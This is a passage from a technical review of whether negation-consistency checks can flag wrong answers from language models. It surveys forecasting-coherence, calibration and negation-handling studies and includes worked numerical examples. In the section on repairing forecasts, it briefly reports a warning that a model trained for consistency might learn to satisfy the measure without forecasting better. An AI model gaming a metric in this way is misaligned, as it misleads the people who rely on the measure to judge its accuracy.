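Suppose N is 10, β is 1 and θ is 0.9. On average, the judge gives the claim 0.83 and its negation 0.17, which sum to one. But the judge draws new samples for each question, so the sum varies from pair to pair. If it counts 9 true samples out of 10 for the claim and 3 out of 10 for the negation, the judgments are 0.83 and 0.33, and their sum is 0.17 too high. The sum varies most for uncertain claims. With the same N and β, its standard deviation is 0.19 when θ is 0.5 and 0.08 when θ is 0.95.

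The example also shows a bias that the check misses. The average judgments of 0.83 and 0.17 are each 0.07 away from the judge's underlying probabilities, but they add up to exactly one.

Most of the violations that Li and colleagues measured in Jev and Qwen are systematic rather than noise of this kind, so a tester can't remove them by asking the same question several times. If noise had caused them, the sums would average one, violations would be largest near 0.5, and averaging repeated answers would shrink them. Jev's violations are largest on uncertain claims, but its sums average 1.05, and averaging its two answers to each question lowered the mean violation only from 0.064 to 0.063. Qwen's first-token sums average 0.74, and its violations barely change with confidence.

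Qwen's stated probabilities miss the complement rule by 0.122 on average, but the signed average is only +0.054 because many misses cancel out. Sensitivity to wording could cause this scatter. It would look like noise across questions, but asking the same question repeatedly would not reveal it.

### Other models and other ways of asking

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on forecasts of stock returns. For each of 100 stock-date combinations, a model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for events about the next day's return. Each event covered one, two or three of four possible ranges, which gives 14 events and seven complement pairs. The model answered each question in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit per unit staked that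 a bettor could guarantee by betting against all 14 answers.

They report no separate figure for complement pairs, but the profit puts an upper bound on the violation. A bettor who stakes one unit, split evenly between the two tickets of a complement pair, is guaranteed a profit of half the negation violation. Having more events to bet on can only raise the guaranteed profit, so the violation of any of the seven pairs is at most twice the profit. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest mean profit, 0.002, so the mean violation of its complement pairs was at most about 0.004. This is roughly a fifteenth of Jev's violation, though on a very different task. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest mean profit, 0.199, which only limits its mean violation to about 0.40.

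Coherence varied by a factor of about 100 across the fifteen models, but accuracy varied little, with the average squared error of the forecasts ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, and a model that had memorised them would be both accurate and coherent. The comparison is also between whole models, as with Jev and Qwen.

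Andrews and Sarkar added remarks from an imaginary user to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts, and the worst of these raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the most harmful was "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The same remark accompanied both the question about an event and the question about its complement, and a model that drifts towards 70% on both will give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In a real system, a passing remark from the user might therefore trigger a flag.

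Noise explains little here too. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times on 95% of questions, and averaging the five answers helped only modestly. Putting an event and its complement in one query lowered the guaranteed profit, and putting all 14 events in one query reduced it almost to zero. This supports sending the two questions separately.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested the rule on text completion instead of yes/no questions. They used twelve Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that had been trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. The test compares the probability of the same word in two places, for example "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" and after "A golden retriever is not a". A suitable word can have a low probability because many other words would also fit, so the researchers rescale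 each probability into an estimate of whether the word is an acceptable continuation. In one illustration, with the small model SmolLM2-135M, "airplane" has a raw probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The rescaled values are 0.58 and 0.001.

If the rescaled values are a and b, the probability that exactly one of the two continuations is acceptable is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. A pair passes if this probability is more than one half, which happens exactly when one value is above 0.5 and the other is below it. Only 16% to 23% of pairs passed, depending on the model, and two other ways of rescaling gave pass rates of 9% to 21%. Model size made little difference. In the Qwen3 family, the pass rate was 17% for the smallest model and 21% for the largest, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

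These failure rates of around 80% don't carry over to a flag on yes/no answers. A word can be an unlikely continuation because people seldom write the sentence, whether or not it is true. Both rescaled values can then be low without the model having accepted anything false, so a failed pair doesn't always contain an error, whereas answering "no" to both questions in a complement pair does.

Better calibration may not remove these failures. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested this idea on other rules of probability, not on claim and negation pairs. Under one rule, a model answering a two-step question should be no more confident about the whole question than about the second step when given the answer to the first. With confidence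 measured by agreement among 16 sampled answers, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters broke this rule on 31% of questions.

Matta and colleagues then looked at changes that improve calibration. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and the misfit between two-step questions and their parts from 0.244 to 0.144, but sensitivity to rewording barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. In a version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on human preferences, calibration improved slightly while the two-step misfit grew by 15%. They write in the abstract that such changes leave violations of the rules "unchanged", a stronger claim than these mixed results support. Even so, the results are a good reason not to take better calibration as evidence that a model's answers will be consistent with one another.

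OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the rule for two-way complements almost perfectly in a 2026 comparison with human judges by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in *Frontiers in Psychology*, which Li and colleagues cite. They also cite Freedman and Toni (2025), who tested the rule under both prompted and token-based readouts. Li and colleagues accept that larger models, or models that reason before they answer, may be more consistent than the one they ran.

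### How many answers a flag would mark

Flagging every same-side pair would mark 42% of Qwen's first-token answers, 12% of its stated answers and 7% of Jev's. These shares limit how well the flag can work. If each system got 20% of the claims wrong, the flag could catch at most about a third of Jev's errors and 60% of the errors in Qwen's stated answers.

The flag on Qwen's first-token answers could catch every error, but at most 48% of the answers it marked could be wrong, because it would mark more than twice as many answers as there are errors. Flagging 42% of the answers at random would also catch about 42% of the errors, so a detection rate of 42% would be no better than chance for this readout. For Jev, the flag could not reach that detection rate. With a model that passes the check as often as GPT-5 did, the flag would catch very few errors, however many the model made.

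The share of flagged answers changes again if the flag marks violations above 0.1 instead of same-side pairs. It would then mark 67% of Qwen's first-token answers, 12% of its stated answers and 19% of Jev's answers. Jev would have a higher share of flagged answers than Qwen's stated readout, but it has a lower share under the same-side rule. A detection rate therefore applies only to the model, readout and cut-off used to measure it.

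## Whether answers that fail the check are wrong more often

A direct test of the flag needs complement pairs with known answers. The tester marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, then compares the error rate of answers in pairs that fail the check with that of answers in pairs that pass. Few such tests exist, and there appears to be no published detection rate or precision for a negation check on any current model. The case for the flag therefore rests on related experiments and on arithmetic.

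Several teams came close to testing whether answers that fail the check are wrong more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecasting questions and found that both models broke the negation rule. They could not yet mark the answers, so they counted contradictions instead of errors. Ghosh and colleagues checked facts against knowledge graphs, which supply the right answers, but they averaged accuracy and consistency separately.

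Paleka and colleagues point out that studying how consistency relates to a forecast's correctness requires a consistency score for each question, to compare with that question's Brier score (the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better). In an appendix they describe a procedure for computing this score. GPT-4o writes questions related to a source question, and the experimenters combine them into logical groups that all contain the source question, then average the violations for each source question. They report no results from this procedure.

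### What two averages leave open

Separate averages for accuracy and consistency reveal very little about whether flagged answers are wrong more often. Suppose a study asks a model to judge 1,000 claims and their 1,000 negations, and finds that 80% of the 2,000 answers are right and 90% of the pairs are consistent. Of the 400 wrong answers, 100 are in the inconsistent pairs, one in each, and the other 300 are in 150 pairs where the model got both forms wrong. But the averages don't show how many of the 100 errors in inconsistent pairs are on the claims, and the user sees only the answers to the claims. The table shows three models that would all produce these averages.

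| Claims wrong | Negations wrong | Wrong on both | Flagged | Flagged and wrong | Detection rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.44 |
| 200 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 25% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 250 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 40% | 100% | 0.70 |

The same two averages are consistent with a flag that never marks a wrong answer and with one that marks only wrong answers. A study that reported the error rates on claims (e1) and negations (e2) separately would show which is closer to the truth, without a new experiment. The share of pairs with two errors would be (e1 + e2 − flagged share)/2, and the detection rate and precision can be calculated from it.

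The last column shows the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common way to compare error scores. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose a model's two wrong answers have negation violations of 0.40 and 0.10, and its three right answers have violations of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. The wrong answer has the higher violation in five of the six wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A yes/no flag produces many ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the detection rate and the share of right answers it flags.

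A score can have an AUROC close to 0.5 even when it accurately measures what it was designed to measure. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a score stops separating right answers from wrong ones whenever it carries little information about correctness, and calls this "proxy failure". The negation violation could measure a model's self-contradiction perfectly and still fail in this way if the causes of the contradiction have little to do with whether the model knows the answer.

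### Errors that come back on a second call

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) does test a related flag on single answers. In one experiment, models answer by clicking on a point in an image, and the flag sets the answer aside if a click from a second call is too far from the first. Like the negation check, this flag misses errors that the model repeats.

A second call to the same model repeated 83% of the errors made by OpenAI's GPT-6.1, 73% of those made by Google's Gemini 3.8 and 64% of those made by Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. Flagging every disagreement at that tolerance would therefore have caught only 17%, 27% and 36% of the errors. When the second call went to a different model, the two calls gave the same wrong point in only 39%, 48% and 29% of cases.

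GPT-6.1 made 23 errors on 260 items, an error rate of 8.8%. The alarm, set to accept 93.1% of the answers, holds back 18. If GPT-6.1 checks itself, the alarm catches 6 of the 23 errors, a detection rate of 26% and a precision of 33%. If another model does the checking, the alarm catches 9 errors, a detection rate of 39% and a precision of 50%. Holding back 18 answers at random would catch one or two errors, so even a model's agreement with itself helps identify wrong answers, although self-checking misses about three quarters of the errors. The difference between 6 and 9 errors is small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for it.

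A negation check might catch an error that a repeated call would reproduce, because the negated question is worded differently. But two wrong answers to a complement pair always look consistent, whereas two wrong clicks from repeated calls can land in different places and be flagged. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The image results suggest putting the negated question to a different model, which is an easy change. The second model would share fewer of the first one's mistakes, but it would also disagree more often, so the system would flag more answers.

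### What a negation flag would have to beat

A flag is worth using only if it does better than simpler ones. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) compares five ways of spotting wrong answers, none of them a negation check, on datasets that include BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. It gives each method's precision and F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The table below shows the detection rates for two Llama 3 models, calculated from these scores as F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1).

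| Basis of the flag | 8B: precision | 8B: detection rate | 70B: precision | 70B: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated before answering | 0.324 | 0.66 | 0.410 | 0.67 |
| Confidence stated after answering | 0.307 | 0.78 | 0.410 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.266 | 0.39 | 0.325 | 0.41 |
| Variation in meaning across sampled answers | 0.334 | 0.75 | 0.427 | 0.77 |
| Replies to follow-up questions (QueRE) | 0.446 | 0.79 | 0.591 | 0.81 |

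QueRE trains a small classifier on the model's replies to a series of follow-up questions, so it needs some questions with known answers. The other methods mostly need known answers only to set a cut-off. Figures within a column are comparable because they cover the same wrong answers, but figures for different datasets are not. The method based on variation in meaning has a precision of 0.334 for the 8B model on BoolQ and 0.970 on a commonsense dataset, where it catches only about 32% of the errors.

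If a model made equally many errors on claims and negations, a same-side flag would have a precision of one half, because exactly one answer in each flagged pair is wrong. That would beat every method in the table for the 8B model and all but QueRE for the 70B model. A high detection rate would be harder to reach. Several of these simple flags catch 75% of the wrong answers, and for a negation flag to match them, the model would have to get the negation right for three out of every four claims that it gets wrong. In the image experiment, a second call to the same model failed to repeat only 17% to 36% of the errors, and some of those differing second answers may have been wrong too. The tasks and models are different, so this is only a guess, but a negation flag looks more likely to mark a few answers fairly precisely than to catch most of the errors.

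### Asking for reasons on both sides

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, tell a model to assume that a claim is true and explain why, then to assume that it is false and explain why. They never ask about the negated claim. A second model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, compares every reason from one set with every reason from the other, in both orders. With three reasons on each side, that makes nine pairs. The consistency score is one minus the average probability of contradiction.

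The method also measures certainty, mainly as the gap between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false". The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of certainty and consistency, which is closer to the lower value than a plain average is. For example, a certainty of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.3 give a confidence of 0.45, compared with a plain average of 0.60.

Wang and colleagues measured this score's calibration error. They grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and averaged the gaps. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 23.53 percentage points with the model's stated confidence to 12.91 with the combined score. For GPT-4o-mini on HoVER, whose claims require checking several facts, it fell from 39.37 to 20.76. They also found that certainty and consistency each captured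 only part of the signal.

A lower calibration error doesn't mean the score picks out wrong answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, giving every answer a score of 0.8 produces a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The stated confidences in this study were far too high, so any score that lowered them would have reduced the calibration error, even if it lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

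The consistency score also rewards a model for not following its instructions. Wang and colleagues use the example claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a model that knows the capital is Canberra says so whether it is told to assume the claim is true or false, its reasons agree and it scores as consistent. An equally knowledgeable model that follows the instructions would argue for Sydney in one case and Canberra in the other, so it would score as inconsistent and be flagged.

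Their fact-checking system uses these scores to decide when to search for evidence. When the model is certain and consistent, the system answers directly. When the model is certain but inconsistent, the system treats the answer as a probable overconfident mistake and searches for evidence on the disputed point. Compared with FIRE, an earlier fact-checker that also searches selectively, the system raised GPT-4o's F1 score on false HoVER claims from 0.66 to 0.76, but lowered the small Mistral 7B model's score on false SciFact claims from 0.57 to 0.53. These results depend on the quality of both the flag and the search that follows it. Comparing the error rate of certain but inconsistent answers with that of certain and consistent ones would test the flag much more directly.

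Older systems used contradictions to choose between answers. In maieutic prompting, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes explanations of why a claim would be true and why it would be false. The method keeps only the explanations for which the model gives opposite verdicts on the explanation and its negation. Calanzone and colleagues place it among the methods that rely on an external reasoning tool while the model is answering, such as a MAX-SAT solver, which looks for the set of true and false values that minimizes the total weight of the rules broken. Cheng and colleagues describe BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stores a model's answers to many questions and uses such a solver to flip the ones that clash with the rest.

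The extra statements can show which half of a failed pair is wrong, which the pair alone cannot do. Suppose a model affirms both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not. If it also says that an albatross is a bird and that every bird is an organism, the solver flips its answer to the negation, because flipping its answer to the claim would contradict those two statements. This works only if the model's other answers are mostly right. Because the solver and the extra questions contribute so much to a system like this, an improvement would be weak evidence about how well the negation check works by itself.

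### Consistent models and accurate models

Cheng and colleagues write that logically consistent models "can be directly verified for correctness without requiring complicated benchmarks". If consistency were that good a sign of correctness, more consistent models should at least be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this on forecasts by eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and o1-preview. They ran most of the models both with and without written reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that they generated from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. They excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

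The table gives the correlations between the forecasters' violations of several rules and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A claim and its negation sum to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A claim and a rewording of it get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
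| P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These figures use the arbitrage metric (a trader's guaranteed profit). Paleka and colleagues also used a second metric, which compares the size of a violation with what sampling noise would produce. With that metric, the correlations for the negation rule were 0.67 and −0.13. Their introduction says that their consistency metrics correlate positively with accuracy on both datasets, which is true of the ten rules together, but consistency on the negation rule correlates negatively with accuracy on the news questions.

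These correlations are all uncertain because there are so few forecasters. The paper lists 15, each a combination of model and prompt, and drops at least one. With 14 forecasters, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.60, and −0.75 to 0.21 for the correlation of −0.36. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. MMLU was therefore about as informative as the negation check on one set of questions and more informative on the other.

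The negation rule may do worse than the conditional probability rule because it is easier to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation rule but fails the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The arbitrage metric is also stricter near 0 and 1, so a cautious forecaster can look more consistent than a bolder, more accurate one. Either effect could turn the correlation negative, though Paleka and colleagues don't test them.

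Even a perfect correlation across models would not show whether a single model's answers are wrong more often when they fail the check. In the invented example below, three models each answer 1,000 claims and their negations.

| Model | Claims wrong | Pairs that fail | Failing pairs with the claim wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| B | 200 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| C | 100 | 40 | 4 | 10% |

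Across the three models, the number of failing pairs rises in step with the number of wrong claims, so the correlation is exactly 1. But within each model, answers that fail the check are wrong just as often as answers that pass, at 30% for model A, 20% for B and 10% for C. The number of failures is therefore enough to rank the models correctly, but a failed check on a single answer from model A gives no information about whether that answer is wrong.

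This can happen because training that teaches a model more facts may also teach it to handle negated sentences, so both kinds of failure become rarer without occurring on the same questions. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of their correlation comes from better models being both more consistent and more accurate. Conversely, if all three models failed on 90 pairs and the claim was wrong in 80 of them for each model, the failure count would not distinguish the models, but a failed check on any one answer would be a strong warning that the answer was wrong.

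*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that high accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent answers. It uses 350 groups of questions, and each group puts the same logical problem in different forms. GPT-5.4, answering without worked examples, was consistent on 86% of the propositional logic problems but only 50% of those with nested negation. If a model got 10% of its answers wrong and half of its answers failed a check, at most one in five of the flagged answers could be wrong. The benchmark builds its questions from templates, so the 50% may not carry over to questions people naturally ask.

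Paleka and colleagues also cite Raj and colleagues (2023), who found little to no correlation between consistency across rewordings and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. This would be expected if a model repeats the same misconception however the question is worded.

### Repairing forecasts with the negation

If a failing pair contains useful information about the right answer, a system should be able to use it to improve its answer. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. They asked it for the probability of a claim and of its negation, treated the two probabilities as market prices, calculated the coherent prices that a trader would move them to, and used the claim's new price as the forecast. They repeated the procedure on the adjusted forecasts for up to four rounds. They also ran the experiment with a reworded claim instead of a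 negated one, and with both. The table gives the results on the news questions, with the usual cut-off of 0.01 for a failing pair.

| Repair | Average negation violation (guaranteed profit) | Negation pairs that fail | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 43% | 0.185 |
| Negation, one round | 0.012 | 33% | 0.204 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 9% | 0.201 |
| Rewording, one round | 0.028 | 49% | 0.176 |
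| Rewording, four rounds | 0.024 | 44% | 0.175 |
| Both, four rounds | 0.003 | 6% | 0.202 |

Four rounds of negation repair cut violation of the negation rule by almost nine tenths but made the forecasts slightly worse. They also increased violation of other rules, including the conditional rule, which tracked accuracy best and whose violation rose from 0.062 to 0.131. Paleka and colleagues conclude that a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to satisfy the measure instead of forecasting better.

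Both repairs average GPT-4o-mini's probability for the claim with a second estimate of the same event. Using its probability for the reworded claim as the second estimate lowered the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.176. Using one minus its probability for the negation raised the score to 0.204, which suggests that the model was less accurate on negated claims than on the original ones.

The size of the increase gives a rough idea of how poor the negated forecasts were. The squared error of a plain average of two forecasts is never more than the mean of their separate squared errors. If the claim alone scores 0.185 and the average scores 0.204, the forecasts from the negation must have scored at least 2 × 0.204 − 0.185, or 0.223. That is closer to the 0.25 of a forecaster who always says 50% than to the 0.185 for the claims.

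This calculation is approximate. The repair averages log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to extreme forecasts than a plain average. Part of the increase could therefore come from overconfidence, although the rewording repair averages in the same way and improved the score. GPT-4o also wrote the negated questions, and a badly written negation would have the same effect as a badly answered one. The experiment covers one small model from 2024, and the Brier scores have no confidence intervals.

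If this model answered negated questions less accurately than the original ones, the error in a failing pair would more often be in the answer to the negated question, which the user never sees. Most flags would then fall on correct answers.

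## How weak handling of negation distorts the flag

A complement pair can fail because the model does not know whether the claim is true, so it guesses on both questions and the guesses clash. The answer that the user sees is then doubtful. A pair can also fail because the model knows the answer but misreads the "not". In that case, the answer that the user sees is probably fine, because the model only went wrong on a question that the tester added.

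Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 claims and their negations, and guesses at random on the other 100, separately for each claim and its negation. On average, it gets 50 of those 100 claims wrong. The two guesses contradict each other for 50 claims, and the model's answer to the claim is wrong in 25 of these, so the flag has a detection rate of 50% and a precision of 50%. If the model also mishandles negation and gets the negations of 90 of the other 900 claims wrong, that adds 90 flags, all on correct answers. The detection rate is still 50%, but the precision drops to 25 out of 140, or 18%.

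Misreading a negation can also flag a wrong answer by luck. A model that repeats a myth normally passes the check, but if it misses the "not", it answers yes to both the claim and its negation and is flagged. If a model misses "not" equally often on right and wrong answers, these flags are no better than random ones.

### Overlooking the "not"

In 2020 Kassner and Schütze found that the models of the time filled the gap in a factual sentence in much the same way whether or not it contained "not". *Language models are not naysayers* found the same insensitivity in larger models three years later. Given "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", for example, a model should avoid continuing with "painkiller". Scores for such wrong continuations, where lower is better, were 0.083 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 0.172 for GPT-3 (175 billion) and 0.195 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained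 to follow instructions. That training did help with reasoning, raising accuracy from 53% for GPT-3 to 77% for InstructGPT on one set of negated questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well in a small trial.

Newer models still overlook negation in open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six benchmarks and negated them, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which almost any other city would be a good answer. For the questions a model had first answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 71% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Larger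 models now seem to make this mistake less often. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the rate was 61% with 4 billion parameters, 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion.

These rates are probably much higher than the failure rates of yes/no pairs, because hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain and a model may take the question for a mistake. Which answers the models repeated matters more for the flag. Across six open-weight models, Yoon and colleagues found that a model was more likely to repeat its answer if it had been confident in it. They traced this to how the models process "not". The models suppress the original answer and promote a favourite alternative, but the suppression can be too weak to overturn a strongly supported answer.

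If yes/no pairs behave the same way, the flag could be worse than random. Suppose a model is sure of 800 claims and gets 40 of them wrong, and is unsure of 200 and gets 60 of them wrong. It overlooks the "not" on 40% of the claims it is sure of and 20% of those it is unsure of, and otherwise answers the negation consistently. The check then flags 360 answers, of which 28 (8%) are wrong. Of the 640 unflagged answers, 72 (11%) are wrong. Yoon and colleagues scored the negated answers only for questions that a model had first answered correctly, so their results don't show whether real models follow this pattern.

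They also retrained Gemma 3 12B to react more strongly to negation. On the benchmark used for training, the share of correct answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97%, and on the other five it rose from 47% to 85%. Accuracy on the original questions stayed at about 22% and 37%, respectively. The model knew no more facts than before, so most of its earlier failures to change an answer can't have come from a lack of knowledge.

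### Flipped questions and double negatives

Yes/no questions are closer to a real negation check, and current models handle them far better. The creators of CRTBench, the benchmark in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, put it to several models in April 2026. Each of its 350 families of questions starts from a base question, for instance whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that the ground is wet if it is raining. Four rewordings follow:

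- The flipped negation ("Is the ground not wet?") reverses the correct answer, so it usually forms a complement pair with the base question.
- The double negation ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?") keeps the correct answer.
- The contrapositive also keeps it, but turns the rule around: "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- A passive-voice version keeps it too, and serves as a control for mere rewording.

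A few families swap the contrapositive or the passive for another logical rewriting. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

| Model | Base questions right | Flipped negation | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
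| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

The benchmark's creators describe each figure in the last three columns as the share of families where the model got both the base question and the reworded one right. That can't be correct, because OpenAI's o4-mini has 99.1% for flipped negation but only 98.6% for the base questions, and a model can't get both right more often than it gets the base question right. The figures aren't accuracy on the reworded questions either. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 38 of the 350 double negations, so its accuracy on them was at most 89%, but its figure is 95.4%.

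The figures fit a measure of agreement, meaning how often the answers to the reworded and base questions match. In the same run, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 base questions but only 5 contrapositives, so at least 19 pairs of answers differ. That leaves at most 271 matches among the benchmark's 290 contrapositives, or 93.4%, which is the published figure. For flipped negation, the numbers fit either agreement or plain accuracy.

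More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.4-mini got all five questions right in 60.3% of families without reasoning and 85.4% with high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% because two large changes cancelled out. Its score on families about nested negation rose from 50% to 94%, while its score on families about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. In the latter families, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions and was wrong each time. Because this answer is neither yes nor no, a tester who turns up the reasoning may get fewer misread negations but more pairs without a verdict. Telling the models to think step by step changed the share of consistent families by at most 1.4 points.

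### A ceiling on precision

These figures show that a negation flag on GPT-5.4-mini would mostly raise false alarms on this benchmark. The model got 4 of the 350 base questions wrong, and its flipped negations failed in 19 families. If those 19 are pairs with clashing answers, the check flags 19 answers and at most 4 of them are wrong, a precision of 21%. If the 19 are instead wrong answers to the flipped questions, the formula for the ceiling, e1/(e1 + e2), gives 4 out of 23, or 17%. Either figure requires all four of the model's errors to fall in failing pairs. A flag that caught all four would still be informative, because only 1.1% of the base answers are wrong, but at least 15 of the 19 warnings would be on correct answers.

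Double negation would make an even worse flag. GPT-5.4-mini's answer to the double negation conflicted with its base answer in 54 families, so the flag's precision could not exceed 4 out of 54, or 7%.

The ceiling is too high to be informative for the other models. GPT-5.4 also got 4 base questions wrong but failed on only 5 flipped negations, so up to 80% of its flags could be right if the figures measure agreement. On the same reading, o4-mini got 5 base questions wrong and had 3 failing pairs, so all 3 flags could be right, but at least 2 errors would go unflagged. The true values depend on how many failures occur on wrong answers, which anyone could count if the benchmark's creators release all the model outputs as planned.

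A negation check would wrongly flag even a perfect model on some of the families, because the base question and the flipped one are not complements. For example, if every dog is a mammal and this animal is a mammal, the correct answer is no to both "Must this animal be a dog?" and "Can we rule out that it is a dog?"

### Rejecting or choosing a statement for its "not"

A model may also notice a "not" but mishandle it, for example by treating negated statements as false. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested whether four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) could judge texts as faithful to the facts or hallucinated. They inserted one "not" into each text so that the correct verdict reversed. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on dialogue replies fell from 78% to 45%. Mistral 7B called almost every negated text hallucinated, correctly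 recognising 578 of the 600 hallucinated texts but only 39 of the 600 faithful ones. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought no consistent improvement.

A model that rejects every negated statement passes a negation check whenever it accepts the original claim and fails whenever it rejects the claim, so the flag only repeats the model's answer. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are true, and the model rejects 50 of the true claims and accepts 150 of the false ones. The check flags all 400 "no" answers, of which 12.5% are wrong, and passes all 600 "yes" answers, of which 25% are wrong, so a user who trusted the flag would avoid the more accurate answers.

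Models that read chest X-rays can have the opposite problem. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models which finding was present on an X-ray. The three options were a finding the X-ray showed, such as "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air), its negation ("no consolidation") and another finding. On 235 questions, MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 7B each chose the negated option 153 times. GPT-4o chose it 25 times, and the medical model LLaVA-Med never did.

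The models might have failed to see the finding or been drawn to the negated wording. To separate these causes, Fang and colleagues took 210 of the questions and replaced the wrong options with findings that were absent from the X-ray, with no "no" in any option. MedGemma 4B's accuracy rose from 30% to 57%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 30% to 46%. The negated wording therefore caused some of their errors, but both models still got around half of the questions wrong without it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62% to 46%. The new options may have been harder for it to tell apart from the right one, since removing a negation can also change other features of a question.

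Fang and colleagues also wrote a rule that replaces "no consolidation" with "consolidation" when the question asks what is present. This raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy on the 235 questions from 31% to 97%. But every replacement the rule makes on this test is correct, because the finding in the negated option is always present. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the model had seen the finding.

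They also asked about absent findings. If an X-ray showed no edema (excess fluid in the lungs), the expected answer to "Which of the following findings is absent?" was "edema", and they counted "no edema" as a contradiction. In one test, between 42 and 504 of 507 answers were contradictions of this kind, depending on the model and prompt. A model that chose "no edema" may well have read the X-ray correctly and gotten only the form of the answer wrong, in which case its error would be very weak evidence that it didn't know the fact.

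### A lean towards yes or no

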